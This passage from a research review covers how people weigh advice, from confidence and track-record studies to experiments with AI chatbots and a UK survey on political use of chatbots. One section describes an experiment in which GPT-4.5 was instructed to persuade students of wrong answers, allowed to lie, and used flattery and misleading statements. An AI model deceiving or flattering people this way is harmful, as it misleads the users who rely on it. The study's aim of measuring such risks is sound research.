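People may also discount advice because it threatens their independence or their good opinion of themselves. If that were the main cause, one might expect heavier discounting in individualist cultures, but Bailey and colleagues did not find it. This test is coarse, because samples from different cultures can differ in many other ways. Suspicion that advisors are dishonest could add to any of these causes. No single explanation covers all the results, and there is no particular reason to expect one that does.

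### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Advisors usually convey how sure they are along with their estimate, and people may use the confidence heuristic, taking a confident advisor to be a knowledgeable one. The best-known test of this idea is Price and Stone (2004). Participants read forecasts from two financial advisors about whether each of 24 stocks would rise or fall. Both advisors always predicted the same direction, but one gave more extreme probabilities, such as an 80% chance of a rise when the other gave 65%. Participants preferred the more extreme, overconfident advisor, even though they saw how the stocks turned out.

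In apparent contrast, Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) found that an error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to that of an unsure one. Their participants read about witnesses in court who had made an error. Tenney and colleagues concluded in favor of the calibration hypothesis, which holds that people presume advisors are well calibrated until evidence shows otherwise, and then punish those whose confidence was unjustified.

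Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tried to explain the difference in *Cheap talk and credibility*. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They spread their probability over 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds, received a message such as "65% confident" for a single band, and then revised their estimates. Accurate answers earned tickets for a lottery with $100 prizes. Participants believed their advisor had seen full-length photographs, so they had good reason to listen.

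Each participant had one of four fictional advisors. Two expressed high confidence, averaging 95%, and two expressed low confidence, averaging 30%. Within each pair, one advisor was right about all of the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five, by two to four bands. Participants learned each person's true weight after revising their estimate. Five more photographs followed, with correct advice, no confidence ratings and no feedback.

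At the end, participants rated their advisor's credibility from 1 to 5. Confident advisors were rated higher than unconfident ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). The unconfident, inaccurate advisor had signalled that its advice might be wrong. Someone who is right 30% of the time will miss five in a row about 17% of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time will almost never do so.

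Advisors' confidence had no detectable effect on how far participants moved. Participants gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, which is surprisingly high for advisors who had just been wrong five times in a row. The 0.54 may be partly an artefact, because Sah and colleagues used the version of the formula that counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

### When checking is impossible or costs something

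The second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, tested what happens when feedback on the advisor's accuracy isn't always free. One group learned after each photograph how far off the advisor had been, a second group did not, and a third could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph. The weights in this table are averages.

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor | Accurate advisor | Inaccurate advisor |
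|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

With free feedback, participants weighted advice by the advisor's accuracy, and the small gap between confident and unconfident advisors could easily be due to chance. They again rated the confident, inaccurate advisor the least credible of the four. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell good advice from bad, and they adopted the confident advisor's answers almost entirely.

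Participants' credibility ratings did not match how much they used the advice. Without feedback, they rated a confident and accurate advisor at 3.54 for credibility, well below the 4.41 that the same advisor received when people could see the results. Yet they gave the advice about as much weight (0.89 without feedback, 0.84 with it). A survey of trust alone would not have shown that people relied on the advice to a similar degree in both cases.

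Giving more weight to a confident stranger's advice is reasonable if advisors who sound sure are usually right more often. Outside the laboratory, confidence and accuracy often go together, though sometimes only weakly. Sah and colleagues deliberately removed this link. Relying on advisors' confidence fails when it is unrelated to their accuracy.

The results from the group that could buy feedback are the most worrying of the three. About 44% of the group bought it at least once. Those with an unconfident advisor bought it an average of 1.58 times out of a possible five, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident advisor. The advisor's accuracy made no difference to how often people bought feedback, so they seldom checked advisors who were confident and wrong, who most needed checking.

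Not buying feedback was often reasonable. It cost a ticket, half the most that participants could earn on a photograph, and it came after the final estimate, so it could help only with later photographs. Still, the price was the same for confident and unconfident advisors. Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisors twice the weight of unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), while confidence made no difference among those who bought it. Participants chose whether to buy, so the comparison doesn't show that buying feedback stopped them from favoring confident advisors, since more careful people may simply have bought it more often.

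Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why Price and Stone's participants kept preferring the overconfident advisor despite seeing the outcomes. The participants made no estimates of their own and apparently had no financial stake in the answers, so they may have paid less attention. The gap in confidence was also only about 15 points, compared with 65 in the photograph experiment.

The stock task also made overconfidence hard to see. Both advisors picked the right direction 18 times out of 24, and each time they were right, the more extreme forecast looked better. Anyone comparing the advisors trial by trial would therefore have favored the overconfident one 18 times to 6. Noticing the overconfidence required comparing average stated confidence with the share of correct forecasts, which few people do in their heads. People may thus notice only gross overconfidence, even when feedback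 is free.

The tenant's question about rent control falls somewhere between the "none" and "for sale" conditions, because she could check some of what the chatbot tells her about rents, but it would take an evening of reading Kholodilin's review. If she behaves like these participants, she is least likely to check when the answer sounds confident.

### When the confidence heuristic works

Relying on confidence makes most sense when both sides want the same outcome, as Thomas and McFadyen assumed when they first proposed a game-theoretic account of the confidence heuristic. If two friends both want a good dinner and only one has heard about the restaurants, she will speak more confidently, and the other does well to go along. A used-car dealer's confidence is not the same kind of evidence, because the dealer and the buyer want different outcomes.

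Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with pairs of students. In their first experiment, 28 pairs tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each partner had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other couldn't see. On most trials, one likeness was good and the other was poor. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. Both earned 40p if they agreed on the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

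The partner with the good likeness prevailed on 61% of trials and the other partner on 32%. In a pilot study, people who had only the poor likenesses had picked the right face 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, they picked it 60% of the time.

In a second experiment, the partners had to judge which of two geometric shapes was closer in size to a third. People can give few reasons for such a judgement, so the partners had to rely more on how sure each sounded. The better-informed partner now prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. In the third experiment, some pairs talked face to face and others typed messages from separate rooms. Pulford and colleagues had expected tone of voice and expression to matter, but the results were the same either way.

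People who more often suggested an answer first also got their way more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. The better-informed partner suggested an answer first on 73% of trials. Among partners with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were more persuasive, so speed and forcefulness are useful clues only when they come from knowledge.

In these experiments, pairs with a common interest usually let the better-informed person decide. That person's confidence probably influenced the partner, but the experiments varied what people knew rather than how confident they sounded, so they did not isolate the effect of confidence the way Sah and colleagues did. Better-informed people may also have persuaded their partners partly by giving better reasons, especially with the faces, where partners compared eyebrows and earrings in detail.

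Pulford and colleagues also cite research in which people moved away from advice they heard before forming a judgement, but towards advice they heard afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's finding that having no prior estimate helps. It is therefore unclear whether the tenant would use advice better if she made up her mind first.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisors

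Even if people reward confidence, whether they penalize an honest advisor for admitting uncertainty depends on how the advisor admits it. In Gaertig and Simmons's *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...* (2023), 17,615 people across 12 studies made predictions for money, mostly about sport. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human advisor. Half or more, depending on the study, saw a forecast with a range, for example that two football teams would probably score 45 points in total, with a 75% chance of between 30 and 60. The rest saw the forecast without a range.

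The range made people slightly more willing to follow the advice. Willingness was higher with a range in 11 of the 12 studies, and significantly so in seven. The difference was about 3 percentage points in most of the sports studies. In the largest of these, the model forecast better than the participants did, but they chose its forecast over their own 33% of the time with a range and 30% without one. When participants predicted other people's tastes with help from a human advisor, a range raised the share of choices that followed the advice from 35% to 41%, and a 95% range worked as well as a narrower 75% one.

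The gain came mainly from people whose own guess lay outside the range. In the study of tastes, a 95% range raised the share of these people who followed the advice from 36% to 46%. Among people whose guess lay inside the range, seeing it made them slightly more willing to follow the advice in seven of the eleven studies that allow the comparison, and less willing in the other four. In one of those four, on predicting Covid deaths, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 with a range and 0.43 without one. Some people may have used the range to check their own guess, and kept it if it fell inside.

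That is sensible when the range is well founded, but participants responded the same way to a worthless one. In one of the baseball studies, a human advisor's forecasts were random numbers. Among people whose own guess lay outside the advisor's range, adding the range still raised the share who followed the forecast from 46% to 59%.

Sah and colleagues made a different comparison when they found that unconfident advisors lost a third of their influence if nobody could check them. They compared an advisor who was 30% sure of a ten-pound band with one who was 95% sure of an equally narrow band, so the first plainly knew less. Gaertig and Simmons compared the same forecast with and without a range. Nobody can know the score of a game in advance, and an advisor who gives a range shows some grasp of how far off the forecast could be. In the study of tastes, participants rated the same forecasts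 as more accurate when they came with a range.

Earlier work by Gaertig and Simmons (2018) similarly found that people sometimes thought better of advisors who gave a reasonably wide range of outcomes for a game than of those who gave a single number. People seem to accept that the world is uncertain, but think less of an advisor who seems to know little about it.

The evidence comes from numerical forecasts, nearly all on topics where people expect uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medicine, where they may want a clear recommendation. Participants also got no feedback on the forecasts they judged, so the studies can't show how people react after following a range that turned out wrong.

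### Learning from a track record

An advisor's track record should be a better guide than their manner. Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice* cites Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), among others, for the finding that people who see the right answers can learn whom to trust. Yaniv and Kleinberger also argued that reputations form unevenly, because people give more weight to the risk of bad advice from a middling advisor than to the chance of good advice. As a result, people treat middling advisors much like bad ones.

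Bailey and colleagues see the same pattern in their averages, where the weight for advisors of unknown quality (0.37) was close to the weight for supposedly poor ones (0.32). The results fit the pattern only loosely, because most participants had only a description of the advisor to judge by and may not have seen a label such as "novice" as very negative.

Showing people a good advisor's record doesn't always make them more likely to follow the advice. In three of their baseball studies, Gaertig and Simmons showed half the participants a set of the advisor's earlier forecasts next to the actual results. In the first, the record raised the share who followed the advice by 9 points, possibly because it also taught them how many hits a game usually has. The second study gave everyone that information separately, and the record lowered the share by 5 points, although the advisor was more accurate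 than the participants. In the third, the record lowered the share by 4 points, which was justified because the forecasts were random.

People who see an advisor's track record see the misses, and even an excellent baseball forecaster misses often. The right comparison is with how often people would have been wrong without the advisor, which the record doesn't show. In Sah and colleagues' studies, the advisor got five photographs all right or all wrong, which is much easier to learn from than a realistic mixture. Chatbots' track records have the same problem.

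### Judging advisors without feedback

On most contested questions, advisors never build a track record, but people still form opinions about who is reliable. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) propose that people do this by noticing who agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer.

The logic is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a person answers two-way questions and is right 71% of the time, and an advisor's errors are independent of theirs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right with probability *a* and the advisor with probability *b*, the rate of agreement is

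$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

If an advisor is right 80% of the time, the advisor and the person judging agree on 63% of questions. If the advisor is right 60% of the time, they agree on 54%. A 20-point gap in accuracy therefore produces a gap of only about 8 points in agreement. Someone who judged accuracy by agreement would also underrate every good advisor. Even a perfect one would agree only 71% of the time, and so would seem no more accurate than the person judging.

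People can learn more from an advisor's agreement if they take their own confidence into account. On questions where a person is 95% likely to be right, and knows it, the better advisor agrees 77% of the time and the worse one 59%, a gap nearly as large as the difference in their accuracy. On questions where the person is guessing, both advisors agree half the time, so agreement doesn't help tell them apart. People should therefore give agreement a lot of weight when they are sure and almost none when they are guessing. They can then discover that an advisor is more accurate than they are, which they could never learn by counting every agreement equally.

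Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 volunteers judge which of two boxes, shown for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. A program adjusted the difficulty to keep each volunteer right about 71% of the time. After each first answer, one of four recorded voices gave advice, beginning or ending with "I'm sure" or "I think". Two of the advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. All four said "I'm sure" equally often, so none could gain trust just by sounding more confident on average.

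The advisors differed in how well their confidence predicted their accuracy. At each level of accuracy, one advisor was no more likely to be right when saying "I'm sure" than when saying "I think", while the other was always right when sure. This report calls that property discrimination, though Pescetelli and Yeung call it calibration. Good discrimination can make an advisor with low average accuracy very useful. The 60% advisor with good discrimination was right every time when sure and only one time in five when unsure, so a listener who noticed this could have followed every "I'm sure" and reversed every "I think".

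Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The accurate advisors had more influence on both groups, as did those with good discrimination. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups.

The experiment had only 23 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of feedback. Without feedback, the volunteers' explicit ratings of the advisors leaned in the right direction but fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment does show that people can learn something about an advisor's quality without feedback on individual answers. But the volunteers had 100 pieces of advice from each advisor to learn from, many more than most people ever hear from one source on one subject.

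The method depends on the person and the advisor making their mistakes independently. If they share mistakes, agreement misleads. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and has two advisors:

- *An independent advisor* is right 80% of the time, and so agrees with the person on 62% of questions.
- *A like-minded advisor* agrees with 90% of the person's answers, whether they are right or wrong, and so is right 66% of the time.

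The like-minded advisor's advice is useless to this person, whose first answer is 70% likely to be right whether the advisor agrees or not. If the independent advisor agrees, that chance rises to 90%. If the independent advisor disagrees, it falls to 37%, and the person should switch answers. Without feedback, though, the like-minded advisor looks much better than the independent one.

Pescetelli and Yeung found such distortions when they made the advisors' judgements depend on the volunteers' own. As Jaquiery summarises their later results, when two advisors were equally accurate, the one who agreed more often had more influence on people who got no feedback. Jaquiery adds that this needn't be a strategy for finding accurate advisors, since people may simply like agreement when it does them no harm.

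Paying attention to their own confidence helps people judge an advisor if the mistakes they share with the advisor fall on questions where they feel unsure. It makes their judgment worse if they are sure and wrong, because an advisor who makes the same mistake then gets the most credit. Such confident errors are rare when people judge dots in a box but arise easily in politics, where people who follow the same news can all be confident of the same falsehood and nothing in everyday life corrects them.

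It is less certain that people go on to choose advisors who agree with them. Jaquiery describes the evidence that people seek out sources that agree with them as moderate, and the evidence that they avoid sources that disagree as poor. But people can make an advisor less independent without avoiding anyone. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2026), which Soll co-wrote, starts from the observation that people asking for advice sometimes share their own tentative conclusion first, although advice improves accuracy most when advisors form their judgements independently. An advisor who has heard that conclusion may drift towards it, and the person then mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation.

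Agreement also affects how sure people feel. Soll, Palley and Rader's *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2022) distinguishes how advice changes a person's best guess from how it changes the range of answers they consider possible, and examines when advice makes overconfidence worse. Someone who hears their own mistake from three like-minded friends may keep the same estimate but stop considering that it could be wrong. If the tenant first tells the chatbot that she thinks the cap is a good idea, and it agrees, she learns something about the cap only if the chatbot would have disagreed had the evidence pointed the other way.

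## Experiments with AI advisors on questions that have a checkable answer

Long before chatbots, psychologists tested how people respond to advice from statistical models, and their results seemed contradictory. In some experiments, people avoided a model's forecasts even when they were better than a person's, while in others, people preferred the model's forecasts.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

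Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) gave participants application data on past business students and asked them to predict how well each student had done. Before the paid round, some participants practised on 15 students and saw the true result each time. Others watched a statistical model make the predictions, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus for the next ten students.

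The participants should all have chosen the model, since their errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on this task and 90–97% larger on a second one, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. But people who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts had seen the model do better. Watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching a person make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion.

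*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite in a judge-advisor experiment. 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who believed it was the average guess of earlier participants gave it 0.30. The advice was the average of 415 guesses, and the "algorithm" was the averaging, so only the label differed. Both groups gave the advice too little weight, because an average of 415 guesses is usually much more accurate than one person's guess. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result of a similar experiment expected aversion.

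The two findings are mostly compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than their own forecasts. Participants turned against the model only after seeing it make mistakes, and nobody in the photograph experiment saw the algorithm make a mistake.

The experiments also made different comparisons. The 2015 studies mostly compared the model with the participant's own judgement, which people tend to overrate whatever the alternative. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, the preference for the algorithm weakened. The 2015 studies also made participants rely entirely on one or the other, whereas a judge-advisor experiment lets them adjust their own estimate part of the way towards the advice. This difference may matter a good deal, since *Overcoming Algorithm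 Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

Some evidence doesn't fit this account. Logg and colleagues cite work from the 1990s in which people kept agreeing more with a computerised "expert system" than with a human, even after seeing the system make mistakes. They also found that professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

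### Weights for AI and human forecasts

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how much weight people gave advice, using source labels closer to the way people now use AI. Their 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice was a number fixed in advance and labelled as coming from the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

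Averaged person by person, the weights were 0.38 for advice from enterprise AI, 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The differences could easily be due to chance. All three are close to 0.39, the average Bailey and colleagues found across earlier advice experiments.

Liu and Sinchaisri also fitted a single weight per source to everyone's answers at once, which gave 0.65 for enterprise AI, now the highest instead of the lowest, and 0.55 for each of the other two sources. The two methods differ because the single fit counts each answer in proportion to the squared distance between first forecast and advice, so a gap of 100 counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 10. The higher figures suggest that people moved a larger share of the way when the advice was far from their own forecast. The person-by-person averages don't support a preference for AI advice, though the 0.65 alone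 might suggest one. The sources also appeared on different tasks, in a fixed order and for only two rounds each, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the label.

When participants saw both AI recommendations together, their final forecasts were about 35% their own first forecast, 37% enterprise AI and 28% personal AI.

In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 30% of rounds with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code. The codes got harder as the game went on, so boredom may explain part of the decline. Still, a small obstacle seems enough to stop many people from getting a second opinion.

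### Five conversations with an assistant

The advice in these experiments was only a number, but a chatbot can also explain its answer, respond to objections and flatter the person asking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn over several conversations how reliable such a chatbot is.

The researchers wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that speeds up (the answer is forwards), and another was whether all the planets would fit between the Earth and the Moon. The questions were meant to be hard and to provoke discussion. Students who tried them got about half right, no better than guessing.

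In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Each then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. Jones and colleagues had assigned it an answer to argue for, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They warned the students that the advisor might not always be correct. The conversations averaged about six messages.

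The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. They covered four questions that the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all four conversations, in two, or in none. The student learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The fifth conversation was the test, on a question the student felt unsure about. The assistant always argued against the student's first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Jones and colleagues then counted how many students switched answers.

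Some students would switch even without good advice, because they were close to guessing in the first place. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues assumed that a student with confidence $c$ (from 0 to 1) would switch by chance with probability

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

The probability of switching by chance falls from 50% for a student with no confidence to zero for one who is certain. Confidence on the final question averaged 21%, so about 40% of students would be expected to switch by chance.

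### What feedback changed

In the fifth and final conversation, 95% of students switched if the assistant had been right in all four earlier ones, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Students adjusted to the assistant's record, but not enough. Whenever the always-wrong assistant had disagreed with a student in the earlier conversations, the student had been right, so a student who noticed this should have kept their own answer in the fifth.

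The students were at least partly aware of the problem. They rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one 4.1. But they couldn't tell that the always-wrong assistant had been instructed to mislead them, and thought honest error was about as likely.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students and no feedback. The assistant's record now made no difference. In the final conversation, 90% of students switched if the assistant had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

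Comparing groups of students tested at different times is risky, so a third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using as the final question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The chance rate of switching was only about 2.8%.

In this experiment, some students had no conversation and saw a single line telling them which answer was correct. Jones and colleagues call this a hint.

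| Share who switched to the assistant's answer in the final round | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Hint only, feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
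| Hint only, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |

*Rows three to six come from the third experiment.*

The third experiment showed the same pattern. The assistant's record made a large difference when students got feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded slightly more students than the always-right one, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The assistant was much more persuasive in conversation, with 42% of students switching after a conversation and 17% after a hint. But a good record helped hints and conversations by a similar amount on the main measure. This suggests that students didn't come to trust the assistant personally as they talked to it. They may have just learned how reliable its answers were, as they might with a thermometer.

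### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues expected people to start out wary and rely on the assistant more as it gave correct answers. Instead, unsure students who got no feedback followed its advice about as often as students who had seen it get four out of four answers right. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in chatbots starts high and then falls rather than rises, but only if they get feedback.

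This describes the unsure students well, though it is partly a ceiling effect, because a rate already near 90% can't rise much. It fits the confident students less well. When the assistant had always been right, 67% of those who got feedback switched, compared with 38% of those who got none, a 29-point gap between groups of roughly 50 people. These students had also learned from the feedback that the assistant was right each time it disagreed with them. Confirmed accuracy thus seems to build trust when trust is not already high.

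The results also help reconcile algorithm aversion with algorithm appreciation. People relied heavily on an AI advisor with no track record, but lost faith in it when feedback showed them its errors, as participants in the 2015 studies did.

### Why nobody learned without feedback

Earlier judge-advisor experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger, and by Pescetelli and Yeung, found that people can learn something about an advisor's quality without being told the correct answers. Jones and colleagues expected the same, but their design removed the most useful clue, which is how often the advisor agrees with answers the person is sure of.

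In the first four conversations, students had answered every question confidently but were right on exactly half. The assistant agreed with them exactly half the time, however accurate it was, so students could not judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them.

The form of the advice may have mattered too. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, participants estimated the dates of historical events. Someone who hears that the US constitution dates from 1450 can tell the advisor is guessing. A wrong answer to a two-option question is rarely so obviously wrong, and the assistant could make up an explanation for it. The students also had only four conversations to learn from, while Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers heard 100 pieces of advice from each advisor.

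Without feedback, people in these experiments failed to judge the chatbot well when agreement was uninformative and the chatbot argued its case fluently. Similar conditions could easily arise outside the laboratory, particularly on subjects where people are often confident but wrong. The experiments don't rule out that people could judge a chatbot without feedback under other conditions.

### When true claims had an advantage

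People might still be protected if false claims were harder to defend. There is some sign of this in the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record. In the experiment without feedback, 88% of students who disagreed with the assistant came to agree with it when it argued for the truth, but only 54% did when it argued for a falsehood. Across all four experiments, the figures for first conversations were 82% and 60%. In the final rounds where the assistant could argue for either side, the gap had almost vanished, with figures of 81% and 78%.

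The students' confidence explains most of the difference. Their first conversations were about questions they felt sure of, but many of their final ones were not. Jones and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that the truth had an advantage of about 1 point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Confident people resisted false claims when they were right but gave way more easily when they were wrong.

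The advantage appeared only in conversation. In the third experiment, among students who got no feedback, true hints did no better in the early rounds (25%) than false ones (32%). Talking a question through may expose the weak points in a false answer.

Despite its instructions, the model conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. Almost half of its concessions were about one puzzle, in which a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but the model had to argue for day 5. If the conversations with concessions are excluded, the overall advantage shrinks and falls just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remains.

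Without feedback, students rejected many of the assistant's early false claims but still relied on it in the final round as much as everyone else did. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

### AI and human advisors

The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. The participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Some played the advisor and were told to argue for an assigned answer, whatever they believed. Others talked to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. Everyone who received advice got feedback, and the advisors had been right either always or half the time.

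Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the rates were 83% and 50%.

A good record also made more difference for the AI than for human advisors. In the final round, 90% of people switched if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, the 2015 studies found that mistakes put people off an algorithm more than they put them off a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour more closely.

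A simpler explanation is that the human advisors often didn't understand the topics. They had seen each question once and tended to get about half wrong. Their messages were typically 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI's. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". The AI did so in about 5%. A bad explanation can make a correct answer look like luck, so people may have given the human advisors little credit even when feedback showed they were right.

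The experiment therefore compares a fluent, well-informed chatbot with a stranger who is improvising, so it doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a physics teacher. Unlike the photograph experiment, it also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the advisor is an AI, because participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human also thought their advisor was an AI.

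Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* preferred the AI's advice, but it didn't change how much they gave to charity. Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they had one, but donations still did not differ when the analysis left out everyone who had mistaken a human for an AI. How much to give depends on people's values and involves money they might otherwise keep, so a good explanation may matter less than it does with a physics puzzle.

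### Flattery and careful thinking

Jones and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with successful persuasion. Flattery, such as a compliment on the participant's reasoning, predicted that the participant would be persuaded, even when it came in the assistant's first message. Misleading statements also predicted success, while appeals to experts or institutions correlated with failure.

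These are correlations, and an assistant may flatter people who already seem ready to agree. Flattery is also not essential to persuasion. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but they were not harder to persuade.

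### How far the results apply

The finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university, because the experiment with older adults always gave feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. Jones and colleagues measured beliefs right after each conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. Participants also had only five short chats in one sitting, which is a poor substitute for studying months of use.

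The largest difference from ordinary use is that the model was instructed to persuade and allowed to lie. It could have answered the questions correctly if asked to. An ordinary chatbot also makes mistakes, but it doesn't normally defend wrong answers deliberately, and it may express doubt when it is unsure.

This matters for deciding whether the students were foolish. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose an honest chatbot gets 95% of such questions right, and its errors are independent of the person's. If it disagrees with one of those confident answers, the chance that the person is right is

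$$\frac{0.55\times0.05}{0.55\times0.05+0.45\times0.95}\approx 6\%$$

Switching would be sensible, so a student who abandoned a confident, correct answer without any feedback may have been applying a good rule to a chatbot that Jones and colleagues had rigged. The experiments are better evidence of how far a trusted chatbot could mislead people than that people were unwise to trust it. The 61% who followed an assistant after seeing it fail four times are harder to excuse.

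People also have little at stake in these questions, which Jones and colleagues suggest made minds easier to change. Confidence shifted by as much as 48 points in their experiments, compared with about 5–15 in typical persuasion studies, many of which concern policy. They say it is unclear how well their results would carry over to politics and ethics, where people hold views that are part of their identity.

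But they do infer that people may struggle to adjust their reliance on chatbots on such subjects. In the experiments, people adjusted only when they promptly learned the right answer, and feedback on real questions is often slow or ambiguous. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was to blame. On historical and political questions, there may never be a decisive answer. For example, the Massachusetts rent cap never reached a vote, so no one can observe what its effects would have been.

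Jones and colleagues tested only the two extremes, an authoritative answer after every conversation and no answer at all. Much real feedback falls between these, such as a news report that contradicts the chatbot or a friend who disputes what it said. People may not fully trust these sources either, and the experiments don't show whether such feedback would make them more cautious.

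## Experiments and surveys on political questions

Many people ask chatbots political questions, though they seldom find out whether the answers were right. To estimate how many did so around Britain's general election of July 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the vote (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, equivalent to an estimated 13% of all eligible voters.

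Luettgau and colleagues describe this as people seeking information relevant to their vote in the week before the election, but the questionnaire covered the past four weeks, and the option people ticked included any "UK current affairs or political issues". When asked separately where they had found out about politics, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 27% for newspapers. So roughly one voter in ten turned to a chatbot about politics that month, but the figures don't separate people deciding how to vote from people following the news.

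Of those who did ask, 89% found the chatbot useful, 87% thought it accurate and 62% thought it politically neutral. They split almost evenly on whether it had influenced their views. These results reflect only users' impressions.

The share is probably higher now. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns were also experimenting before the November midterms with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them.

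### What people learn by asking

Luettgau and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether people learn as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web. 1,147 British adults rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, eight true and eight false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each then researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or with a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

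Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. It widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 in the statistical model's units, and by 0.02 more with chatbots than with search. The margin of error on the 0.02 is −0.09 to 0.13, so the true difference could be half as large as the benefit of research itself. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, and search users in about 20.

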